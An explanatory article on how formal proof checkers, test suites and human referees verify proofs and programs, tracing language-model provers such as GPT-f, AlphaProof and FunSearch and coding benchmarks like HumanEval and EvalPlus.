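# How mathematicians and computer scientists use language models for proofs, and why checking a program is different

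## What a proof checker, a test and a referee each establish

A large language model (a "model" for short) is a system that learns to predict text. Models can write mathematical proofs and computer programs, but their output tends to look right even when it's wrong, so anyone who wants to rely on it needs a way to check it. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language, so that a small program can check each step, or in ordinary prose for an expert to read. Programmers mostly run their program on some inputs and see whether the answers are right. These methods are all decades older than language models, and they establish different things.

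### Formal proofs and the kernel

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined proof precisely enough that a machine could apply the definition. In Nesterov's restatement (*Can AI truly prove anything?*, 2026), a proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. The last entry is the theorem. Checking such a list takes patience but no insight. However, Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has ever tried to submit a paper in this form.

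Proof assistants are software that makes formal proof practical. van Doorn (2024), in *The internals of Lean*, distinguishes them from two other kinds of software. A computer algebra system calculates quickly and is usually right, while an automated theorem prover takes a statement and either finds a proof or fails. A proof assistant checks a proof that the user supplies along with the statement. Isabelle and Rocq (Coq until 2025) are two well-known examples. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a project for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

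Much of Lean's appeal comes from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts review. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that by October 2026 it held nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and some research topics. Someone who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it.

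Lean users type tactics, which are short commands like "split into cases" or "do the algebra", instead of writing out Hilbert's small steps. Each tactic is a program that works out the details and produces a proof term, an explicit expression in Lean's core logic. That logic treats a statement as a type, in roughly the sense that "integer" is a type in programming, and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type. Checking a proof then means checking that an expression has the right type. The part of a proof assistant that does this is its kernel, which Rocq's documentation also describes as a type checker.

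Tactics can be large, complicated and full of bugs. If a faulty tactic builds a bad term, the kernel rejects it, which is why Lean's manual states that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness (the property of never accepting a proof of a false statement). This design is called the de Bruijn criterion. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, quotes Adam Chlipala's explanation that "we can ignore the possibility of bugs during search". Lean's kernel is small enough that outsiders have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself, and can run the same proofs through them.

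### A theorem in Lean, line by line

In September 2024 a beginner, rzeta0 (2024), in *trouble starting a simple proof (n^2+n is even)*, asked Lean's community chat for help with a first theorem. The argument on paper is short. Every natural number n is either 2m or 2m + 1 for some m, and in both cases a factor of 2 comes out of n² + n. Damiano Testa replied with a compact Lean proof, and the version below follows the same plan:

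```lean
import Mathlib.Tactic

theorem sq_add_self_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k : ℕ, n^2 + n = 2*k := by
  obtain ⟨m, h | h⟩ := Nat.even_or_odd' n
  · use m * (2*m + 1)
    rw [h]
    ring
  · use (m + 1) * (2*m + 1)
    rw [h]
    ring
```

The `import` line loads Mathlib's tactics. The next line gives the theorem's name and statement: for any natural number `n`, there exists (`∃`) a natural number `k` with n² + n = 2k, so n² + n is even. The marker `:= by` ends the statement and starts the proof.

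The `obtain` line uses a Mathlib theorem that every natural number has the form 2m or 2m + 1. It takes `m` from the theorem and splits the proof into two cases, each introduced by a dot, with `h` as the name for the equation in each (n = 2m or n = 2m + 1). When n is 2m, the user has to name a number whose double is n² + n, and the `use` line gives m(2m + 1). The command `rw [h]` then replaces n with 2m, and the tactic `ring` proves by routine algebra that (2m)² + 2m equals 2m(2m + 1). The last three lines do the same for n = 2m + 1, with (m + 1)(2m + 1) as the number.

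Everything before `:= by` is the statement and everything after it is the proof. A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proof, however long it is, but has to read the statement. If the author had typed ℝ, the real numbers, instead of the second ℕ, k could be a fraction. The theorem would then also hold for n² + n + 1, which is always odd, so Lean would certify a true statement that has nothing to do with evenness. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal claim behind it. The kernel has no access to the informal claim, so people have to judge faithfulness.

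Lean also lets the user leave the proof out:

```lean
theorem sq_add_self_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k : ℕ, n^2 + n = 2*k := sorry
```

The word `sorry` is a placeholder. Lean accepts the line with a warning, and later theorems can build on this one as if it had a proof, so a user can sketch a long argument before filling it in. `sorry` works by using an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one allows picking an element from any nonempty type, and one makes related objects equal once they are grouped into classes. The axiom behind `sorry` differs from these because it can prove any statement, even a false one. Users can also declare such an axiom themselves. An example in Lean's *Axioms* declares the proposition `False` as an axiom and derives 2 = 5 in one line.

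For this reason Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on, even indirectly, and the command `#print axioms` lists them. In another thread, the beginner rzeta0 (2024) worried that a long proof might rest on an unproved lemma without anyone noticing, and Kyle Miller pointed to this command. The command is useful because Lean's editor shows blue ticks beside a finished theorem even when an earlier lemma contains a `sorry`.

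Lean's manual recommends an additional check, using a tool called comparator, for proofs from untrustworthy sources. It classes code as "malicious" if it goes out of its way to trick the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. To use comparator, a trusted person writes a challenge file containing the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the other party sends back a file with the gap filled. In a toy example from *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the challenge is to define a number `large` and prove that 37 is less than it, and the solution is 38 with a one-word proof. Comparator confirms that the two statements match down to every definition they use, that the proof uses no unauthorized axiom, and, at its strictest setting, that several independently written kernels accept the proof.

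A checked proof still depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. Here that includes Lean's logic, the tool itself, the absence of a bug common to all the kernels, and the wording of the challenge. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug, since patched, that made a bogus proof appear checked.

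### Forty passing tests

Adding 41 to the expression in the Lean theorem gives n² + n + 41, which is prime for every n from 0, where it equals 41, to 39, where it equals 1601. At n = 40 it equals 40 × 41 + 41, or 41², which is not prime. Testing the first forty cases would therefore turn up no counterexample to the false claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n.

Developers approve most software by testing it. A test suite is a finite set of inputs with expected results, and each pass establishes that the program gave the right result on that input, on that occasion. A single failure is much more informative because it establishes that something is wrong. The Lean proof about n² + n covers every n at once because it works with an unspecified m instead of trying particular numbers.

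Testing a function on every possible input would be as good as a proof. This is easy for a function that takes a single byte, since there are only 256 inputs. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

Testing has the advantage over proof that it runs the actual program on an actual machine. Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that programmers test the machine instructions a compiler produces from their source code, so thorough tests should expose the compiler's mistakes as well as their own. A proof about the source code may assume that the compiler is correct.

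### Reading by experts

A referee reads a natural-language proof, which is written for people and leaves out most of the steps. The author writes "clearly" or "by a standard argument", and the reader fills in the missing steps or decides that they could be filled in. The reader takes results from earlier papers on trust. Nobody can verify everything their work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a trust bottleneck.

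Refereeing usually works well, but errors sometimes go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it was accepted until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890. Experts are liable to miss an author's mistake because a step that seems obvious to one specialist often seems obvious to another. *Accepted proofs* (2023), a survey of how mathematicians come to accept a proof, is sceptical about both human and computer proofs, with one section on famous recent mistakes and another on "growing myths about the correctness of computer-proofs".

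Long, intricate proofs are the hardest to referee. Thomas Hales used formal proof to convince others that his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, was correct. By his own figures, this took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof script. Slides from Lean (2026) quote Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, as saying he still had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own arguments. A team led by Johan Commelin then verified the argument in Lean, and it needed only minor corrections. According to the slides, the team did this without fully understanding the proof, whereas a referee would need to understand it.

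A referee can also judge whether a result is interesting. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers mathematician and former journal editor, told the Simons Foundation that journals judge this separately from whether a paper is correct. Lean will certify that 17 + 18 = 35, however uninteresting the result. A good referee also notices when a definition is odd or a theorem is weaker than the one described in the introduction. Lean's kernel doesn't catch these errors because they are in the statement rather than the proof.

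### Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

In the proof that n² + n is even, somebody had to come up with the expression m(2m + 1), but confirming that it works only takes multiplying out brackets. Finding a proof is generally harder than checking one. A checker goes through a formal proof once, so its work grows roughly with the proof's length, unless some steps involve large calculations. A person or program looking for a proof has to choose among many possible steps at every point, and most choices don't lead to a proof. With 50 plausible moves at each of ten steps, there are about 10¹⁷ sequences to consider. Logicians have known since the 1930s that, even in principle, no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists, although a program can always determine whether a given formal proof is valid.

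The gap between the effort of finding a proof and the effort of checking it is smaller for natural-language proofs, because a referee may need months to reconstruct what the author left out. A proof checker can verify a formal proof regardless of where it came from. A model can produce a thousand failed attempts and one valid proof, and the checker's kernel will identify the valid one with little computation.

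### Specifications, and two programs with proofs

Nothing in this is special to numbers. A program is also a precise object, and one can prove theorems about it, provided that somebody first writes down what it is supposed to do. A precise statement of that kind is a specification. For a function that sorts a list of numbers it has two parts: the output must be in order, and it must be a rearrangement of the input. Drop the requirement that the output rearrange the input, and a function that always returns the empty list is correct. Drop the one about order, and a function that hands back its input untouched will do. In Lean the full specification of a function `sort` could read:

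```lean
theorem sort_correct (xs : List ℕ) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort xs) ∧ List.Perm (sort xs) xs := sorry
```

Here `xs` is any list of natural numbers, `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that earlier entries never exceed later ones, `∧` means "and", and `Perm` means "is a rearrangement of". Replacing the `sorry` with a proof would formally verify the function. A test suite might check that [3, 1, 2] sorts to [1, 2, 3], along with a few dozen similar cases. The theorem covers all lists, though not how long the sorting takes. No proof of a specification can show whether it captures what its author wanted.

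Before language models, people had proved that a few practical programs meet their specifications, at great expense. The best-known is seL4, a microkernel, or stripped-down core of an operating system (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). It has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used Isabelle to prove that the microkernel's C code always behaves as an abstract specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop during a system call, and resists buffer overflow attacks.

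The team worked with three layers. The top layer is an abstract specification, which describes the effect of each system call in logical terms. The middle layer is an executable specification, which a translator generated from a prototype in the language Haskell, and the bottom layer is the C code. The team proved that each layer does only what the layer above allows. In the proof connecting the top two layers, most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every system call. For example, every reference in use must point to an object of the expected kind.

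Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the proof reached it. Verification exposed another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification. In one place, the code checked for "no interrupt" by comparing a value with NULL, although the hardware signals it with 0xFF. Many of these simple defects could have crashed the system or opened a security hole. Klein and colleagues concluded that ordinary testing may miss more simple, obvious defects than one would expect.

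The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 for tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2. The proof was 200,000 lines long for 8,700 lines of C, and Trustworthy Systems, the research group responsible, estimated that it would fill roughly 3,500 printed pages. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify. Even so, Heiser (2009) put the cost of verification at $6 million, compared with $87 million for a conventional high-level security certification. The $87 million figure is based on an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line.

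The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the 600 lines of assembly code, the boot code and the cache management were correct. Klein and colleagues concede that the proof guarantees only that the program has the same bugs as its specification. They argue that the specification is still much simpler to reason about, and a third of the size of the code when both are written in the same notation. The group later extended the proofs to the compiled binary and to security properties. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein and colleagues (2014) write that security proofs break when the logic is wrong, the assumptions are unrealistic, or the property doesn't mean what people thought. They did not consider faulty logic a problem in practice with Isabelle. Their confidentiality theorem, which took about 41 person-months, gives very little assurance against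 an attacker who learns secrets by timing the system, because none of their models include time.

CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, addresses the assumption about compilers. Its specification is that compiling a program must not change what the program does. Leroy writes it as follows:

∀ S, C, B ∉ Wrong: Comp(S) = OK(C) ∧ S ⇓ B ⟹ C ⇓ B

If the compiler turns source program S into machine program C without reporting an error, and running S produces behaviour B, with B ∉ Wrong, then running C produces B too. The condition B ∉ Wrong excludes source programs that do something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Leroy notes that a compiler that always reported an error would satisfy this guarantee but be useless. He leaves it to testing to establish whether CompCert can compile the programs people care about.

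The first version took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, 76% of them proof. Leroy avoided some of the proof work by verifying a checker instead of the program that finds the answer. One stage of the compiler assigns variables to the processor's few registers so that no variable overwrites another that is still in use. A good method for this is difficult to prove correct, so an unverified program finds an assignment and a small verified checker examines it, stopping the compilation if the assignment fails the check. The rest of CompCert's trusted base includes an unverified parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn the Coq code into a running program, and Coq itself, which worried Leroy least. He thought the most delicate part was whether his formal definition of C agrees with the language standard and with what programmers actually do.

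Yang, Chen and colleagues tested the result independently in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They spent three years feeding randomly generated programs to compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, in software that millions of people were already using. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), they write that the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they could not get to produce wrong code, despite six CPU-years of trying.

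By 2018 CompCert had grown to around 100,000 lines of Coq and taken 6 person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. Heiser wrote in 2009 that formal code verification could handle about 10,000 lines of C. At seL4's rate, which is only a rough guide, the proof for a million-line program would have taken about 2,300 person-years.

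## 2020 to 2024: models trained and filtered by proof checkers

Starting in 2020, researchers built systems that pair a language model with a proof checker. The model proposes a step or a whole proof, and the checker accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects it, the model tries again, sometimes with the checker's error message or the remaining goals added to its input. Because accepted steps and proofs are correct, researchers can use them as new examples to train the model before the next round.

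New examples were valuable because people had written so few formal proofs. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) put the largest collection, written for Isabelle, at less than 0.6 gigabytes, orders of magnitude smaller than the datasets then commonly used to train models on language or images.

### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. The chance that 500 independent attempts all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A sound checker identifies any correct attempt, so the model and checker together solve the problem about 99.3% of the time.

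Of the 500 attempts, about 5 are right and 495 are wrong. If the checker also accepts 1% of wrong attempts, it accepts the 5 right ones and about 5 wrong ones. Only about half of what it accepts is then right, and making more attempts doesn't change that proportion.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, τ the probability that the checker accepts a right attempt, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Someone who makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random is right with probability

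S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

Here s is the chance that the checker accepts a given attempt, and a is the chance that it accepts the attempt and the attempt is right. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and leaves a/s, the share of accepted attempts that are right. With p = 1% and a checker that never rejects a right attempt, the formula gives:

| Attempts | Success with a sound checker | Success if the checker accepts 1% of wrong attempts |
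|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50.2% |
| No limit | 100% | 50.3% |

With ten attempts, the faulty checker does almost as well as the sound one, so a small trial wouldn't reveal the fault. The fault matters more on harder problems: if one attempt in a thousand is right, only 9% of the attempts the same checker accepts are right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that rejecting right attempts does much less damage than accepting wrong ones, because the user can generate more attempts. They surveyed 20 papers on checking model output and classed the checker as free of false acceptances in eight, all of which used a proof checker. They put test suites for programs in the other group. When a checker used in training accepts wrong answers, those answers enter the data for the next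 model.

The 99.3% figure assumes that every attempt has the same 1% chance of success, which is reasonable for one problem but not for a collection. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, was right in 27% of its attempts on a set of competition problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. Iyengar calculates 61% from the success rates on individual problems. This figure is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

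*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a checker matters when a model makes many attempts at the same problem. With 100 attempts per problem, the right final answer appeared at least once for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 it appeared for 98.44%. However, these were word problems with answers in ordinary prose, so there was no proof checker to pick out the right one. The researchers instead chose answers by majority vote or with a second model that scored them, and the best result rose only from 40.50% with 100 attempts to 41.41% with 10,000.

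### GPT-f: one step at a time

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) described GPT-f, an OpenAI system that was one of the first to use the loop with a language model. GPT-f wrote proofs in Metamath, a formal language so simple that a few hundred lines of code can check its proofs. Metamath has only one kind of step, which is to pick an earlier theorem and substitute expressions for its variables so that its conclusion matches the current goal. The theorem's hypotheses, if any, become the new goals.

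For example, the goal might be to prove 3 + 2 = 5 in a library that defines 5 as 4 + 1. One available theorem is that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Matching its conclusion to the goal makes A equal to 3 + 2 and C equal to 5, but doesn't determine B. Choosing 4 + 1 for B gives two new goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is the definition of 5. The expression 4 + 1 doesn't appear in the original goal, so a person or program has to come up with it, like the m(2m + 1) in the proof that n² + n is even. Traditional theorem provers were poor at this, and Polu and Sutskever hoped a language model would be better.

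Their model had 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers), tiny by today's standards. They trained it on web pages, then on mathematical text and code, and finally on about 3 million proof steps from the 38,000 theorems in Metamath's main library. To prove a theorem, the model proposed 32 steps for the current goal. The checker discarded the invalid steps, and the goals produced by the valid ones went into a queue. The search then moved to the goal ranked highest by the model's probabilities, and stopped after 128 goals.

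Polu and Sutskever next ran this search on the theorems in the training set. They added the proofs it found to the training data and labelled every goal the search had visited as proved or unproved. The model learned from these labels to predict which goals were provable, and its predictions replaced the original way of ordering the queue. After two rounds, the system proved 47.2% of validation theorems, up from 42.6%. Training on the new proofs alone would have raised this only to 43.2%, so most of the gain came from learning to recognize unpromising goals.

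Going from 2 to 32 attempts per theorem also raised the share of theorems proved from 42.9% to 56.5%, although each doubling added less than the one before. On a final set of about 1,000 theorems held out from training, GPT-f proved 56.22%, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. Metamath's maintainers accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs into their library, all of them shorter proofs of theorems the library already contained.

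Metamath is simple and has no tactics like Lean's `ring`, so even adding two 18-digit numbers took an average of 94 steps. Each extra step was another chance for the search to go wrong.

### Draft, Sketch, and Prove: from prose to a formal outline

Mathematicians usually work out an argument informally before the details, and far more informal mathematics exists than formal. Jiang and colleagues built a system that took advantage of this. A person or a model drafts a proof in prose, a second model turns the draft into a formal outline with gaps, and an automated prover tries to fill the gaps.

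One of their examples is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft completes a square, and the outline, written in Isabelle, follows it closely:

1. It is enough to prove that 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1.
2. Expanding the square, (a − 5/28)² = a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)².
3. A square is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least 0.
4. Multiplying by 28 gives 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28.
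5. Since 25/28 is less than 1, the inequality in line 1 follows.

Each claim in the outline is a formal statement without a justification. To fill each of these gaps, the prover first tries 11 common tactics and then Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes the goal to several automated theorem provers. If it fills every gap, Isabelle checks the complete proof. The researchers counted a proof only if it contained neither `sorry` nor `oops`, the Isabelle commands for leaving a proof unfinished.

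They tested the system on miniF2F, a collection of 488 high-school competition problems with formal statements. The automated prover alone solved 20.9% of the 244 problems in the test half. The system solved 39.3% with human-written drafts and 100 outlines per problem, and 38.9% with drafts from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text. Over the whole collection, it solved 200 problems with human drafts and 199 with Minerva's. Skipping the draft lowered the test result to 34.0%, and asking the model for a complete formal proof instead of an outline lowered it to 30.3%.

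A draft could be useful even if it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues read 50 of Minerva's drafts that had led to valid formal proofs and found that 29 were entirely right, 16 contained a clear error, and 5 were nonsense that merely restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 flawed cases, the outline used little of the draft and the prover found a proof without it. In the other 8, the model writing the outline skipped or corrected the bad step. Wrong ideas therefore do little harm when a checker examines the final proof, but a checked formal proof does not show that the prose version beside it is right.

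Model-written drafts had one advantage over human ones, because a model could write a hundred different drafts for each problem. The system solved a problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad with a Minerva draft but failed with the human proof. The researchers guess that people sometimes leave gaps too wide for an automated prover.

### AlphaProof: learning from 80 million statements

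AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, ran the loop on a much larger scale. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and becomes more likely to repeat those with higher rewards. DeepMind had used the method for AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game for one player. A position consists of the current hypotheses and goals, and a move is a tactic. The system loses one point per move, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several, only the longest branch counts toward the score, which encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

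A network with 3 billion parameters suggested tactics and estimated how many steps remained in the proof, and a tree search used both to choose which branch to explore next. The network learned first from code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 examples of tactics people had used in Mathlib.

A theorem prover needs many different statements to work on, unlike a chess program, which can start every game from the same position. People had formalized far too few, so the team turned to autoformalization, in which AI translates mathematics from natural language into a formal language. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand, which the team used to begin training a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to translate. The model turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.

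Many of these translations were unfaithful. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translator produced a correct statement 60% of the time, and only 33% of the time in combinatorics. This mattered little for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and the kernel checks the result just as reliably. AlphaProof chose at random which to attempt, and both successful proofs and successful disproofs became training data. Unlike Polu and Sutskever, Hubert and colleagues discarded the failed attempts, but they used the record of failures to prioritize problems that AlphaProof solved on some attempts and not others.

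This main stage of training took about 80,000 TPU days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. The translation had taken another 100,000 TPU days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof could also continue training on the problem itself. A Gemini model generated hundreds of thousands of variations, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results, and a copy of AlphaProof trained on them. On 258 past non-geometry olympiad problems, a search using 12 TPU hours per problem solved 43.7%. The extra training raised this to 58.3% but used 500 TPU days per problem, a thousand times as much computation.

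On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that its systems had performed at silver-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. Human experts first translated the problems into Lean, and each of AlphaProof's solutions then took two to three days, far longer than contestants get.

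Some of the problems, such as finding all functions with a certain property, required an answer as well as a proof. Lean can only check a proof once the answer is part of the statement. Hubert and colleagues therefore had Gemini generate 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth. AlphaProof then focused its full proof attempts on the remaining candidates.

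These systems went out of date quickly. A later version of GPT-f, adapted to Lean, solved 36.6% of miniF2F's test problems. By 2025 the open model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had reached 88.9%, and AlphaProof solved 99.6% of a corrected version, which left little room for improvement on the benchmark. AlphaProof has since been surpassed by general-purpose models that write proofs in ordinary prose and by agents that use Lean on open research problems.

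### FunSearch: scoring a construction

FunSearch, another DeepMind system, used a checker that gives a score instead of a pass or fail. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem. The problem concerns a grid that wraps around at the edges, where each point is a list of n numbers and each number is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find how large it can be. For n = 2, the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6.

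To build cap sets, the FunSearch researchers wrote a simple program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest priority, skipping any that would complete a line. The model wrote the function that assigns the priorities, not the cap set itself. An evaluator ran each version and recorded the size of the resulting set. FunSearch then put two of the better functions into the next prompt, and the model wrote a third. The model received no further training, so all the improvement came from the growing pool of programs.

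After about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points for n = 8, where the previous record was 496. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. The result is easy to verify because any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program only has to confirm that this third point is outside the set for each of the 130,816 pairs. The check establishes that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not that 512 is the maximum, which would require a proof about every larger set.

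The researchers also studied how fast the largest cap sets grow as n increases. If the size grows roughly like Cⁿ, the best earlier constructions showed that C is at least 2.2180. A function found by FunSearch raised this bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the code, they noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and they reached 2.2202 by restricting the search to symmetric constructions. The best upper bound they cite is 2.756.

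Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope. FunSearch can score a set with 500 points above one with 490 and build on it, whereas a proof checker rejects a nearly finished proof and a hopeless one alike. GPT-f and AlphaProof avoided this problem by checking individual steps and learning to estimate how promising the remaining goals were. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that searches for formal proofs lagged behind the frontier of human knowledge, but this is no longer true.

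### Missing statements and missing definitions

In 2014 Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, predicted that mathematicians might one day write papers in a language that software would convert into formal mathematics, giving an error message wherever it could not follow a step. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) reports that his fellow panellists were incredulous. Ten years later, software was good at checking formal mathematics but not at converting papers into it.

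Every proof system described above needed a formal statement before it could start. GPT-f took its theorems from the Metamath library, and Jiang and colleagues assumed that each problem came with a formal version. AlphaProof's translator was good enough to supply training problems, and in a side experiment it correctly formalized three of the 2024 olympiad problems. But for the competition itself, the team relied on experts to formalize the problems. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to express in Lean that they still had no working version after a day.

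The other obstacle was Mathlib's limited coverage. It then lacked some basic notions of olympiad geometry, such as the circle inscribed in a triangle. Many of these problems were therefore impractical to state, so DeepMind needed a separate system for geometry. Research mathematics was much further out of reach because a new theorem often concerns objects defined in recent papers, and somebody has to define those objects in Lean and prove their basic properties before a prover can attempt the theorem. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof worked with a fixed library of concepts, and that research would require adding new ones.

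Even the benchmarks contained bad statements. Hubert and colleagues found problems in miniF2F that were false as formalized, and others with hypotheses that contradicted each other. A system can't prove a false statement, so it loses a point it might have earned on the intended problem. If the hypotheses contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a system can get full credit without doing the mathematics, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

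## Since 2021: coding models judged by tests

Checking a program with a proof checker requires a specification, and few programmers write one. Researchers have therefore judged coding models by running their programs on test suites, much as programmers judge each other's work. This has made progress easy to measure, but on closer inspection researchers have repeatedly found that some incorrect programs pass the tests and some correct ones fail.

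### HumanEval and pass@k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, OpenAI's first model for code, and HumanEval, the benchmark that set the pattern for later ones. HumanEval has 164 Python problems, which the researchers wrote by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub. For each problem, the model is given a function's name and a short description, and it writes the function. In one problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Positions count from 0, so [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 5 + 7 = 12.

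Earlier benchmarks often scored a program by how closely its text matched a reference solution. This works badly because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often matched the reference more closely than correct ones. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Each problem had 7.7 tests on average.

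Their main measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. Making k attempts and recording whether any passed would give a noisy estimate, so they generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. Averaging the result over all the problems gives the benchmark score. Suppose, for example, that 2 of 5 attempts pass and k is 2. There are 10 ways to choose two attempts and 3 ways to choose two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 64% here, and it is too low on average.

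Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. GPT-3, a general-purpose model from the year before, solved none. But the 100-attempt score assumes that somebody has tests to pick out the program that works. With 100 attempts and the tests, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 77.5%. It solved 44.5% when the researchers didn't run the tests to choose among the 100 programs, and instead took the one to which the model gave the highest average probability.

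### EvalPlus: eighty times as many tests

Two years later, GPT-4 solved 88.4% of HumanEval with a single attempt per problem. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) checked how many of the accepted programs were right. Their tool, EvalPlus, gives ChatGPT the reference solution to each problem and has it suggest about 30 inputs. It then makes small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about a thousand more. EvalPlus runs the model's program and the reference solution on every input and compares their outputs. It raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6, by the paper's count, to 764.

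One of the programs this caught was meant to return the numbers that two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. ChatGPT's solution sorted the numbers correctly and then converted them to a set, a Python structure that doesn't keep things in order. This short function makes the same mistake:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
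```

The second line finds the shared numbers and sorts them, and the third undoes the sorting. The mistake is easy to miss because a set of small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4 usually comes out in order anyway, and HumanEval's tests happened to use such numbers. With [6, 8, 1] as both lists, the function returns [8, 1, 6].

Scores fell for almost every model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt each, for four of the 26 models:

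| Model | Original tests | With EvalPlus tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |

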